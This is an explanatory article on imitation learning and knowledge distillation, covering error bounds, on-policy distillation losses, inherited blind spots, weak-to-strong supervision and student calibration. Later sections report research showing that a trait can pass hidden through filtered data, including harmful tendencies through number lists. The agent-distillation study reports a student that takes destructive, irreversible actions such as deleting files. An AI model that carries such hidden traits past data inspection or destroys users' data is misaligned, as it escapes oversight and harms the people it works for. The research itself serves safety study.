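The length of the run doesn't appear in the bound. With a million possible policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 recorded runs are enough to keep the loss below 1% of $R$, whether each run has 50 steps or 5,000. If the agent can earn a reward at every step, $R$ grows with the length of the run, so the loss grows linearly, as with DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair.

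The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert and the student start in the same situation and meet the same chance events, they go through identical situations until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree somewhere in the run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so an error measured on the expert's runs also holds for the student's. A run without disagreement earns the full reward, and a run with at least one disagreement loses at most $R$.

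This doesn't contradict the classical bound, which takes the error rate as given. A student with a 1% error rate at each of 100 steps disagrees with its expert at least once in 63% of runs. Foster and colleagues show that this share must fall as the number of recorded runs increases, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the runs.

They tested the prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. The student's shortfall, as a share of the expert's reward, did not grow noticeably with length, and in the Atari game it shrank. But in a third task, where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, the student did worse on longer strings. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy, which becomes more complex as the strings get longer.

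All these students had the same architecture as their experts, so they could in principle copy them exactly, but a compressed student often can't. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the student can't represent the expert's policy, the error of next-token prediction, relative to the best student the architecture allows, grows with the length of the sequence. They also prove that no next-token training objective can avoid this. The reassuring result may therefore fail when a large expert is distilled into a small student. It also weakens for experts that choose at random, because the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the length if there are rewards at every step.

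Foster and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on plain copying for every class of policies. They still expect consulting the expert to help with particular problems, and construct an example with only two decisions. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second action can easily repair a mistake in the first. Plain copying has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can succeed by learning only the repair.

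### Expert, student or random situations

Czarnecki and colleagues measured how much the choice of situations matters. They generated 1,000 random grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with walls, rewards and squares that ended the game, and trained an expert in each. They then trained students on situations the expert reached, situations the student reached, or situations drawn from a uniform distribution. In all three cases, the student learned to match the expert's probabilities in those situations.

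| Source of the situations | Training steps needed to match the expert's score | Where it matched the expert best |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 (baseline) | The student's own situations |
| Expert | About 3 times as many | The expert's situations |
| Uniform | About 10 times as many | The whole grid |

Training on the student's situations also gave a better match across the whole grid than training on the expert's. An expert that rarely varies its actions visits only a small part of the grid, even if its own training taught it what to do elsewhere, so a student trained on the expert's situations never sees the rest. The gap closed when the experts acted more randomly. Uniform sampling covers the whole grid, but most of its samples are squares that don't matter for the score, and it isn't practical in larger problems.

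The threefold and tenfold differences may not carry over to neural networks. These students stored separate probabilities for each square, so nothing they learned about one square helped them in another.

Training on the student's situations also has a mathematical drawback. Each update changes the student's policy, which changes the situations it will visit next, and the usual update ignores this second effect. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that such updates don't, in general, follow the slope of any loss. They still converge in simple cases, but once the student also learns from rewards, training can cycle forever. The researchers show this with an expert that can tell apart two situations that look the same to the student. Adding a reward for reaching situations where the student agrees with the expert fixes the problem.

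### The student writes and the expert scores

A language model that learns from its expert's texts is also doing plain copying. During training it continues the expert's text, but in use it must continue its own, including any errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias. The expert's texts are often better than the student's, as *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, but a student trained only on them gets no practice recovering from a bad step.

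On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the expert, whose parameters stay fixed, computes its own probability for each token the student wrote, or for every possible token at each position. A loss compares these probabilities with the student's, the student's parameters change slightly, and the updated student writes the next answers. Unlike DAgger, which keeps all the situations it has collected, on-policy distillation normally uses only text from the current student.

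The method gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for the final answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* credits it to Agarwal and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as generalized knowledge distillation. *Pass the Baton* (2026) calls it standard in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. According to *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 used this kind of token-by-token feedback from several experts.

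Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, give an idea of how much computing a small experiment needs. They ran everything on four Nvidia GH200 processors, two for training the student and two for writing and scoring the answers. Each update used 64 answers of up to 12,000 tokens. With the usual loss, a student of 1.7 billion parameters raised its average score on five sets of mathematics problems from 29.0% to 44.4%. Its score peaked after about 120 updates, or about 7,700 answers. Another student, already trained to reason at length, averaged 43.9% both before and after distillation, although its expert was more than four times its size.

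Longer answers take more computation to write, score and learn from, and *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that each additional stretch of text brings a smaller improvement. One possible reason is that the expert's scores become less useful late in an answer, as *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues, because the student's text has drifted away from anything the expert would write. The student then gets no useful correction and keeps drifting, which can further shorten the useful part of the answer as training continues.

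*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* disputes that this is the whole explanation. Its experiments let the expert take over late in a task, at the points where an untrained student disagreed with it most. The expert could still finish tasks from there, and it did better than the student in every environment. So the expert could act well from a bad position, at least in these tasks, but that doesn't guarantee that its scores for the student's next token are useful. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) similarly distinguishes solving a problem from scratch from guiding a student whose partial solution already contains errors, and suggests training the expert to guide.

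### Why the usual loss barely corrects confident tokens

Even when the expert's scores are good, the usual loss makes little use of them where the student is already sure. This loss estimates reverse KL from the single token the student wrote. Let $p_S$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities that the student and the expert give that token. The loss is

$$L = -A \log p_S, \qquad A = \log p_E - \log p_S$$

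where $A$ counts as a fixed number during the update. It is negative when the expert finds the token less likely than the student does.

To find the size of the correction, let $z$ be the student's score for the token and $C$ the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all the other tokens. The softmax gives $\log p_S = z - \log(e^z + C)$. Its slope with respect to $z$ is $1 - e^z/(e^z + C)$, which is $1 - p_S$. The slope of the loss is therefore

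$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -A\,(1 - p_S)$$

The factor $1 - p_S$ shrinks towards zero as the student becomes more confident in the token, even if the ratio of the expert's probability to the student's stays the same. In every row of this table, that ratio is one half.

| Student's probability | Expert's probability | Factor $1 - p_S$ | Correction, usual loss | Correction, Bernoulli loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
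| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.495 |
| 0.999 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.00069 | 0.4995 |

A student that is 99.9% sure gets a correction 500 times smaller than one that is 50% sure.

Some of the missing correction comes on the rare occasions when the student writes a token to which it gives a low probability, but the correction is still weak on average. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 0.99 while the expert gives each 0.5. In 99 draws out of 100, the student writes the first token and the slope is about 0.007. In the remaining draw it writes the second, to which the expert gives fifty times the probability that the student does, and the slope is 3.9. The average is 0.045, and 85% of it comes from that one draw. Under forward KL with the expert's full distribution,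 the slope would be 0.49 every time.

In Cao and colleagues' main experiment, the student assigned a probability above 0.9 to 72% of the tokens, but these tokens received only 2.4% of the total correction. When the researchers trained a student on only these tokens, it still improved substantially. The expert therefore did not agree with all of them, and its scores on them were useful for training.

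Their alternative, the Bernoulli loss, treats each token as a yes-or-no question of whether it comes next. Its slope is $p_S - p_E$, as in the last column of the table. With this loss, the share of the correction that went to confident tokens rose to 46.5%, and the student's average score rose from 44.4% to 51.8%. The gain was about the same in three separate training runs. It also remained when the researchers scaled the updates down to the usual size, so larger steps don't explain it. With three other pairs of expert and student, each trained once, the gain was only 1 to 2 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the pair.

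The student trained with the Bernoulli loss also became less certain, giving fewer tokens a probability above 0.9. More correction of confident tokens evidently lowered the student's confidence. With the usual loss, part of the student's confidence may therefore be left over from before distillation, because training hardly changed its confident predictions, even where the expert was undecided.

### Confidence where there was no training

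The loss adds up the mismatches between student and expert over the situations in the training data, so a situation that never occurs there contributes nothing. In such a situation, the student's confidence in its choice of action could be 0.4 or 0.99 without changing the loss.

Czarnecki and colleagues' grid worlds show this most clearly. Each square has its own action probabilities, so a square that never comes up in training keeps its initial probabilities, whatever the expert would do there. A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so training changes its output even in situations left out of the training data, but only as a side effect. Because a softmax always produces probabilities that add up to 1, the student has no special output for those situations.

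Suppose a student network has learned to drive from recordings of an expert that always stayed in the middle of its lane, and the student's car now has two wheels on the verge. If the camera image resembles the straight roads in the recordings, the student might give "steer straight" a probability of 0.97. A second student, trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights, might give it 0.40. Both could match the expert perfectly on every recorded image, so neither the first student's confidence nor the second's doubt is evidence of what the expert would do on the verge.

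Training on the student's own situations helps because a student that drifts onto the verge is then trained on what the expert would do there. But the student's confidence also affects which situations it is trained on. If it gives an action a probability of 0.001, it takes that action about once in a thousand visits, so it gets almost no training on the situations that follow. As the student improves, it also stops making its early mistakes, and the situations they led to disappear from its new data. DAgger keeps the old recordings of those situations, but on-policy distillation normally doesn't, so later updates can change the student's confidence there without any check against the expert.

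## Which of the expert's skills and blind spots does the student take over?

Even in situations that training covers well, a student usually copies its expert only in part. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the expert's, and performance is how well the student does the task. The simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of cases in which both make the same top choice. A student that outperforms its expert can't agree with it in every case. For example, if the expert is right in 80% of cases and the student in 85%, they must disagree in at least 5%.

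### How closely students match their experts

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) began with students that had the same architecture as their experts, so a perfect copy was possible. One expert, a small network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, got about 85% of new digits right. Its student trained on the expert's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 images of other handwritten characters. The two then agreed on over 99% of new digits, and the student was no more accurate than its expert.

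The result was different on CIFAR-100, a harder task in which a network sorts small photographs into 100 categories. A larger student agreed with its expert on fewer than 80% of new images. With little training data, the student was also more accurate than the expert. Adding artificial images made the student agree with the expert more often but lowered its accuracy. When the expert was an ensemble of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement.

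Even that figure is too high a measure of what the student took from its expert, because two accurate networks agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues checked this by training other students on a different expert, and these often agreed with the first expert almost as well as its own students did.

The main obstacle to matching the expert seems to be the training itself. Larger students and more data helped only a little, and with heavily altered images the student often disagreed with the expert even on its own training examples. The researchers also started a student from a blend of random weights and the expert's final weights. When the expert's weights made up 37.5% of the blend, agreement on the training images reached nearly 100%, but at 25% it stayed low. Starting the student from the same random weights the expert had started from made almost no difference (77.1% agreement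 on new images, against 77.2%).

A student with higher fidelity, meaning one that matches its expert more closely, sometimes performs better, but not always. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, the students that gained most from distillation also matched their experts best. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that in language models, agreement with the expert was only weakly related to performance, and negatively related on two sets of arithmetic problems. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated but not always the most accurate.

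A more capable expert doesn't always produce a more capable student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained the same kind of student with four experts and got the worst result from the most capable one. The student trained with that expert stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, throughout training. According to the paper, the expert's choices differed too much from the student's for the expert's scores to give useful guidance.

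### A student that outlasted its expert

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), the expert was a neural network trained with rewards to keep a simulated grid of 14 substations running. When a line carries too much current, the expert can reroute power by reconnecting equipment inside a substation. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded the expert only in stressed states, with at least one line above 85% of its limit, and sampled three of its actions in each. From these recordings they built a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to reach one of 100 leaves, each with a fixed action. They also built a random forest, which combines 100 larger trees.

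| Controller | Agreement with the expert's top choice | Three-week runs completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 3 |
| Expert | – | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 59 |

Both students did much better than the expert. The forest did as well as the tree, although it agreed with the expert far less often.

The students also based their choices on different inputs than the expert did. To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of each input and measured the effect on each controller. The expert relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. In the simulated grid, the connections apparently predicted the expert's actions well enough. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may do badly if the same connections occur with different electrical conditions.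 In one run that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

The paper suggests three possible reasons for the students' success. First, the expert's training was incomplete, so it still chose somewhat randomly among actions with similar probabilities, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Second, the recordings contained only states in which the choice mattered. Third, trees are good at using on-or-off inputs such as connections. Making the expert always take its most probable action would show how much of the gain came from removing the randomness.

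### Random errors average out and systematic ones do not

Suppose two expert drivers each choose wrongly 5% of the time. They face 100 equally common kinds of situation, and in each they either brake or drive on. The first expert makes mistakes at random, 5% of the time in every kind of situation. The second is always right in 95 kinds and always wrong in the other five, which all involve plastic bags on the road. The student sees 100 recordings of each kind, learns how often its expert took each action, and then always takes the more frequent one.

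| | Expert with random errors | Expert with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert correct | 95% | 95% |
| Student correct | 100% | 95% |
| Student agrees with the expert | 95% | 100% |
| Student correct with plastic bags | 100% | 0% |

The first student is trained on about 95 right actions and 5 wrong ones in each kind of situation, so it learns the right action every time. Even with only three recordings of a kind, the wrong actions would outnumber the right ones less than 1% of the time. The second student is trained on 100 recordings of the expert braking hard for plastic bags and none of any other response to them. It learns the error as if it were correct, with a confidence near 1, and more recordings of the same expert would not change that.

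The student with the lower fidelity drives better, and a similar effect may explain why some of the Atari students beat their experts. But the averaging works only if the student takes its most probable action. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it will make the first expert's slips about as often as the expert did.

Whether an error looks random also depends on the student's input. An expert that misjudges distances whenever the sun is low makes a systematic error. If the student's input doesn't show the sun, these mistakes look like occasional random errors, and the student may average them out.

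### Experiments on inherited blind spots

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether students inherit a particular expert's weaknesses. They altered photographs very slightly so that an expert classifier got them wrong, then showed them to students trained with and without that expert. The photographs fooled the student trained without the expert 44.2% of the time, and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the method. With another pair of networks, the researchers also tried photographs designed to fool an unrelated third network. These fooled distilled and ordinary students about equally often, so distillation had passed on the expert's own weakness without making the students easier to fool in general.

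The effect was modest, and it disappeared when the expert was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, an older design that processes images differently. Distillation also passed on experts' strengths. One expert had learned to ignore changes in colour and gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. The figure was 71.3% for a student trained without distillation and 82.1% for a distilled student, although the distilled student's training included no recoloured images.

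In another test, the expert classified faces by gender and was less accurate for one racial group. The researchers chose the student's training images so that a student trained on them without the expert did about equally well for every group. Distillation from the expert raised the student's overall accuracy, but accuracy rose less for that group than for the others, so the student became unfair too.

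Ojha and colleagues explain these results by the expert's decision boundary, the line that separates the inputs it puts in one category from those it puts in another. A true label only shows which side of the line an example belongs on, and many different lines can fit the same labels. The expert's scores also show how far each example is from its line. Take the simplest case, a linear classifier that computes the score

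$$z = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_m x_m + b$$

from $m$ inputs. It has $m+1$ unknown numbers, so the scores for $m+1$ suitable examples determine all of them. With two inputs, three examples are enough. A student that matches those scores has the expert's entire boundary, including the parts that are in the wrong place, even if none of its training examples came from there.

Deep networks follow this only roughly. The researchers trained an expert on plain and coloured digits, then distilled it into a student using only the plain ones. On coloured digits, the overlap between the student's predictions and the expert's was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for a student trained without the expert.

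Language models can inherit errors too. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), the expert was trained on a text in which every "the" was replaced with "tha", and the students learned the misspelling from the expert.

In on-policy distillation, the expert may have a blind spot in how it scores other models' text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an expert that gave its best scores to the student's overlong, repetitive answers. The student learned that preference and picked up a narrow set of bad habits instead of the expert's way of reasoning. A different expert, which gave better scores to short, correct answers, raised its student's accuracy by 16.2 points. Checking only an expert's own answers may therefore miss some of its blind spots.

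### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, the training data had some visible connection to what the student inherited. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design:

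1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The model continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that refers to the trait or isn't a well-formed list of numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal. They ask the same of a control student, which trained on numbers from the model without the trait.

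In the best-known example from Cloud and colleagues, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. They also found that a tendency towards harmful answers could spread from the teacher to the student through lists of numbers.

They gave a mathematical argument for why this works when expert and student start from the same weights. Suppose both start at $\theta_0$, and a small amount of training has moved the expert to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. For any input, the expert's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the expert's own change is

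$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the expert's change, whatever the input. Training on numbers can move the student towards the same weights that make the expert prefer owls. If the two networks start from different weights, their outputs differ mostly because of those starting weights rather than $\Delta$, so the argument no longer applies. The argument also requires $\Delta$ to be small, which may be why shared starting weights didn't help in Stanton and colleagues' experiments, where the experts had trained for a long time.

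### How far the effect extends

van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the result in the language model Qwen, found a weaker effect in Gemma, and found almost none in Ministral. When they replaced the numbers with chess moves, the effect remained but was generally weaker. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in 78% of its answers when asked for its favourite politician, compared with 0.06% for its control. But for a few animals, such as the elephant, training made the student less likely to name the expert's favourite. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the expert's numbers from the control's (an AUROC of 0.53), so inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the trait.

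A skill can also be passed on this way. The expert in *Beyond Owls* (2026) had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. Students with the same base model trained on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the best reached 59.8%, compared with 26.6% for a control. A student with a different base model gained almost nothing.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal when given the prompt used in training, which called it ChatGPT, but in only 0.9% when the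 prompt called it Qwen. A test that doesn't use the training prompt could therefore easily miss an inherited trait.

Researchers also disagree about whether shared starting weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are, because the student needs the same internal links between a trait and its traces in the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with the small Pythia language models, whose starting weights and training data order they could vary separately.

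| What expert and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The last column leaves out students that showed no clear effect, so the typical rise between different models was even smaller. Shared weights are evidently not necessary, but in Pythia they made the effect much stronger. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights, which contradicts Nief and colleagues' claim that it depends on LoRA. Some of Tang and colleagues' strongest results between different models came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

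On-policy distillation passed traits on more consistently. The expert had learned from articles that presented the bear as everyone's favourite animal. A filter removed any student text that mentioned the bear, but the loss still compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Among the small Pythia models, starting the expert and student from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

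The preference passes to the student partly because the expert gives "bear" a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would, even in text that mentions no animals, and the student learns to match it. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced this transfer. Filtering the text is therefore not enough if the soft targets still contain the trait.

### Inherited habits in agents

A student agent that can delete files may inherit a more harmful trait than a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an expert on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. The expert then wrote plans for 400 safe tasks, such as listing the contents of a folder. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest.

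They tested the student on tasks that allowed either a destructive or a non-destructive action, such as "Dealing with a suspicious file", where it could delete, archive or flag the file. When the expert and student were both based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate varied widely across three training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. In a simulation that carried out the agent's commands over several turns, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

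Only part of this came from the expert's habit. The researchers trained a control student whose expert had seen the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of the destructive ones. In the single-turn test, distillation made this student more destructive too. When agents could investigate a case before acting, that general effect disappeared, but the effect of the expert's habit remained.

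Filtering may also have left information about the expert's bias in the data. The filter kept between 64 and 245 of the biased expert's 400 plans, but nearly all of the control experts' plans. Each remaining plan looked harmless, but the set as a whole still differed from an ordinary one. Dang and colleagues note that checking examples one at a time can miss such a pattern.

### The Tutor, the Junior and the Senior

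An expert's limits can also pass to the student through the design of the training scheme. A team called Binbinchen built one for a 2020 competition in running a simulated power grid, and Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, later analysed and improved it. The grid had 36 or so substations and 66,918 possible switching actions. The scheme has four stages:

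1. The Teacher, a search program, simulates every action whenever a line is above 92.5% of its limit, takes the one that lowers the highest load most, and records it. The team kept the 208 most frequent actions.
2. The Tutor, a rule-based agent, simulates these 208 actions whenever a line is above 90% of its limit and takes the one with the lowest predicted load at the next step.
3. The Junior, a neural network, learns to predict the Tutor's choices.
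4. The Senior, a network of the same shape, starts with the Junior's weights and continues training by reward.

The Junior, the student network, predicted the exact choice of the Tutor, its expert, only 37% of the time, but the Tutor's choice was among the Junior's top 20 in 92% of cases. Some misses may be near-ties, in which the Junior's choice was almost as good.

The next table traces four of the Tutor's limits to the Senior.

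| Limit of the Tutor | How it reaches the Senior | Can training by reward remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| It knows only 208 actions | The network has only 208 outputs | No |
| It switches only above 90% load | A fixed rule outside the network | No |
| It looks only one step ahead | The Junior's weights | In principle |
| It relies on imperfect forecasts | The Junior's weights | In principle |

The short list of actions is the most serious limit. The Teacher chose the actions by frequency, so the list may lack the only remedy for a rare failure, and the Senior can't discover an action for which it has no output. Binbinchen reduced this risk by taking 62 of the 208 actions from runs in which the Teacher deliberately disconnected important lines.

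The Tutor looks only one step ahead, so it may choose an action that helps now but leads to trouble an hour later. The Junior learns that choice, but further training can correct it because the Senior's reward depends on what happens afterwards. The Senior starts from the Junior's weights, however, so it will rarely try actions to which the Junior gave a very low probability.

The results don't clearly show that training by reward made such corrections. In the original competition, the Senior scored 52.42 and the Tutor 44.69. But on a later version of the simulator, Lehna and colleagues found that the original Senior did poorly with all thirty random seeds. They then improved the Tutor by hand. They searched for actions that would keep the grid stable even if another line failed, which added 300 actions to the list. Giving these priority raised the Tutor's average score from 38.44 to 41.88.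 A rule that returned the grid to its original layout in calm periods raised it to 48.90.

A new Senior with the longer list and the same rule scored 49.12, not a significant difference. It sent power through different substations than the Tutor did, so training by reward had changed its policy, and it chose actions faster. But the gains in score came from the longer list and the new rules, and Lehna and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on having the right set of actions.

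### When the student is abler than its expert

The expert can also be the weaker of the two. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a model of people supervising AI systems that are abler than they are. They fine-tuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones and compared the results with the same large models trained on the correct labels. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

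$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% right, its student gets 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels gets 90%, then the supervisor's student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

The students usually outperformed their supervisors. A large model has already learned a lot about language before it is trained on the labels, so the labels mostly show it which task to do. But the students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median student recovered only about a quarter of the gap on standard language tasks.

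An added confidence loss raised this to nearly 80%. It trains the student partly on the supervisor's labels and partly on its own current answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(w, s) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\hat{s}, s)$$

$s$ stands for the student's probabilities, $w$ for the supervisor's label, and $\hat{s}$ for the student's current answer turned into a hard target. CE is the cross-entropy, the log-likelihood loss extended to soft targets. Suppose the supervisor's label gives answer A a probability of 1, and the student gives answer B a probability of 0.6. Without the added loss, training pushes the probability of B towards 0. With $\alpha = 0.75$, training pushes it towards 0.75 as long as B remains the student's answer, so the student can keep answering B even though the supervisor's label is A.

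Burns and colleagues found that students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. But the loss also reinforces the student's answer when the student is wrong and the supervisor is right. In the example, the student's confidence in B rises from 0.6 to 0.75 without any new evidence for B. The method therefore depends on the student's first answers being better than the supervisor's. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

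Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. They consider students that predict numbers and measure errors by the mean squared difference. If the student could represent the truth, and any weighted average of two policies it can represent is also one it can represent, then the best fit to the supervisor's labels satisfies

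$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement between them}$$

For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the supervisor's labels by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student improves on the supervisor because it can't reproduce some of the supervisor's errors. If the student can represent a blind spot exactly, it will fit those labels too, and the bound then doesn't guarantee any improvement.

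## What does the student's confidence measure?

When training works as intended, a student's confidence in an action is an estimate of how likely the expert is to take that action. Whether the action is right affects training only through the expert's choices.

### A forecast of the expert

At the junction from earlier, 700 of 1,000 recorded drivers pull out and 300 wait, and all the recordings look the same to the student. If the student gives pulling out a probability of $q$, its average log-likelihood loss (log loss for short) is

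$$L(q) = -0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q)$$

The slope of this loss is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.7$. Any other value gives a higher loss, so the best student outputs the share of drivers who pulled out.

The same is true with more actions, and with an expert that sees more than the student does. Let $s$ be everything the expert sees, $o$ the part of it that the student sees, and $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ the expert's probability for action $a$. The best student's probability is then

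$$p(a \mid o) = \Pr(\text{expert does } a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_E(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big]$$

The student's confidence in an action, given an observation $o$, is how often the expert takes that action, averaged over all the training situations that look like $o$ to the student. Soft targets lead to the same result under forward KL at a temperature of 1.

### Where the remaining loss comes from

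Even the best student usually has some loss left. To see where it comes from, take a single recorded action $A$ and write the student's loss as

$$-\log q(A \mid o) = -\log \pi_E(A \mid s) + \log \frac{\pi_E(A \mid s)}{p(A \mid o)} + \log \frac{p(A \mid o)}{q(A \mid o)}$$

Everything on the right cancels except $-\log q(A \mid o)$, so the equation always holds. Averaging each term over the training data gives

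$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{H(A \mid s)}_{\text{expert's randomness}} + \underbrace{I(A; s \mid o)}_{\text{hidden information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]}_{\text{student's own error}}$$

$H(A \mid s)$ is the average entropy of the expert's policy. The mutual information $I(A; s \mid o)$ measures how much seeing everything the expert saw would improve predictions of its actions. None of the three can be negative.

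Suppose that in half of the recordings at the junction, another driver waves the expert on, but the student's camera doesn't show the wave. The expert pulls out with probability 0.99 after a wave and 0.41 without one, for an average of 0.70. The student hasn't finished training and gives pulling out a probability of 0.80. Its loss is 0.92 bits per decision, made up as follows.

| Part of the loss | Bits | What would remove it |
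|---|---|---|
| Expert's randomness | 0.53 | An expert that always does the same thing in the same situation |
| Hidden information | 0.35 | A camera that shows the wave |
| Student's own error | 0.04 | More training, more data or a larger student |

I calculated these numbers from how often the expert pulled out, without knowing whether pulling out was safe. If all 700 drivers who pulled out had caused accidents, the table and the best student's confidence of 0.70 would be the same.

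Nor does the expert's randomness show whether several actions were equally good or the expert simply didn't know which was best.

The derivation depends on the loss. With reverse KL, the best student takes the geometric mean of the expert's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, instead of their ordinary average. At the junction, the expert pulls out only 70% of the time, but that student would be 89% confident in pulling out, so its confidence is not even a calibrated forecast of the expert.

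### Four situations

The next table applies the result to four situations on the road, for a student that has learned its expert's policy well.

| Situation | What the expert does | Student's likely confidence | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light | Always stops, which is right | 0.99 | Low |
| Broken-down van with room on both sides | Passes left or right equally often, both safe | 0.50 | Low |
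| Plastic bag blowing across a motorway | Always brakes hard, which is wrong | 0.97 | High |
| Two wheels on the verge, never seen in training | Unknown to the student | Anything, such as 0.40 or 0.97 | Unknown, possibly high |

The student's uncertainty about the van is harmless because either side will do. Its confident choice about the plastic bag is wrong, even though it correctly predicted what the expert would do.

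Average scores can hide this. In a hypothetical test of 60 red lights, 30 vans and 10 plastic bags, the student's mean confidence is 0.84 and 90 of its 100 decisions are correct, so on average it looks slightly underconfident. Yet it makes all ten mistakes with a confidence of 0.97. Its expected calibration error is 0.24 for the event "this is correct", and more than half of that comes from the vans, where every decision is correct. For the event "the expert would do this", the error is only about 0.01.

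The confidence in the last row depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned to new inputs. Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, tested this with image classifiers. One of their students classified 71.9% of ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs correctly, with a calibration error of 0.096. When they added artificial frost to the photographs, accuracy fell to 51.0% and the calibration error nearly doubled, to 0.188. Their measure of overconfidence also rose, so the student's confidence did not fall enough to match its accuracy. The expert did about as badly on the frosted photographs (51.8% correct, with an error of 0.177), so distillation was probably not the main cause.

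### Students that miss the expert's choice and still run the grid

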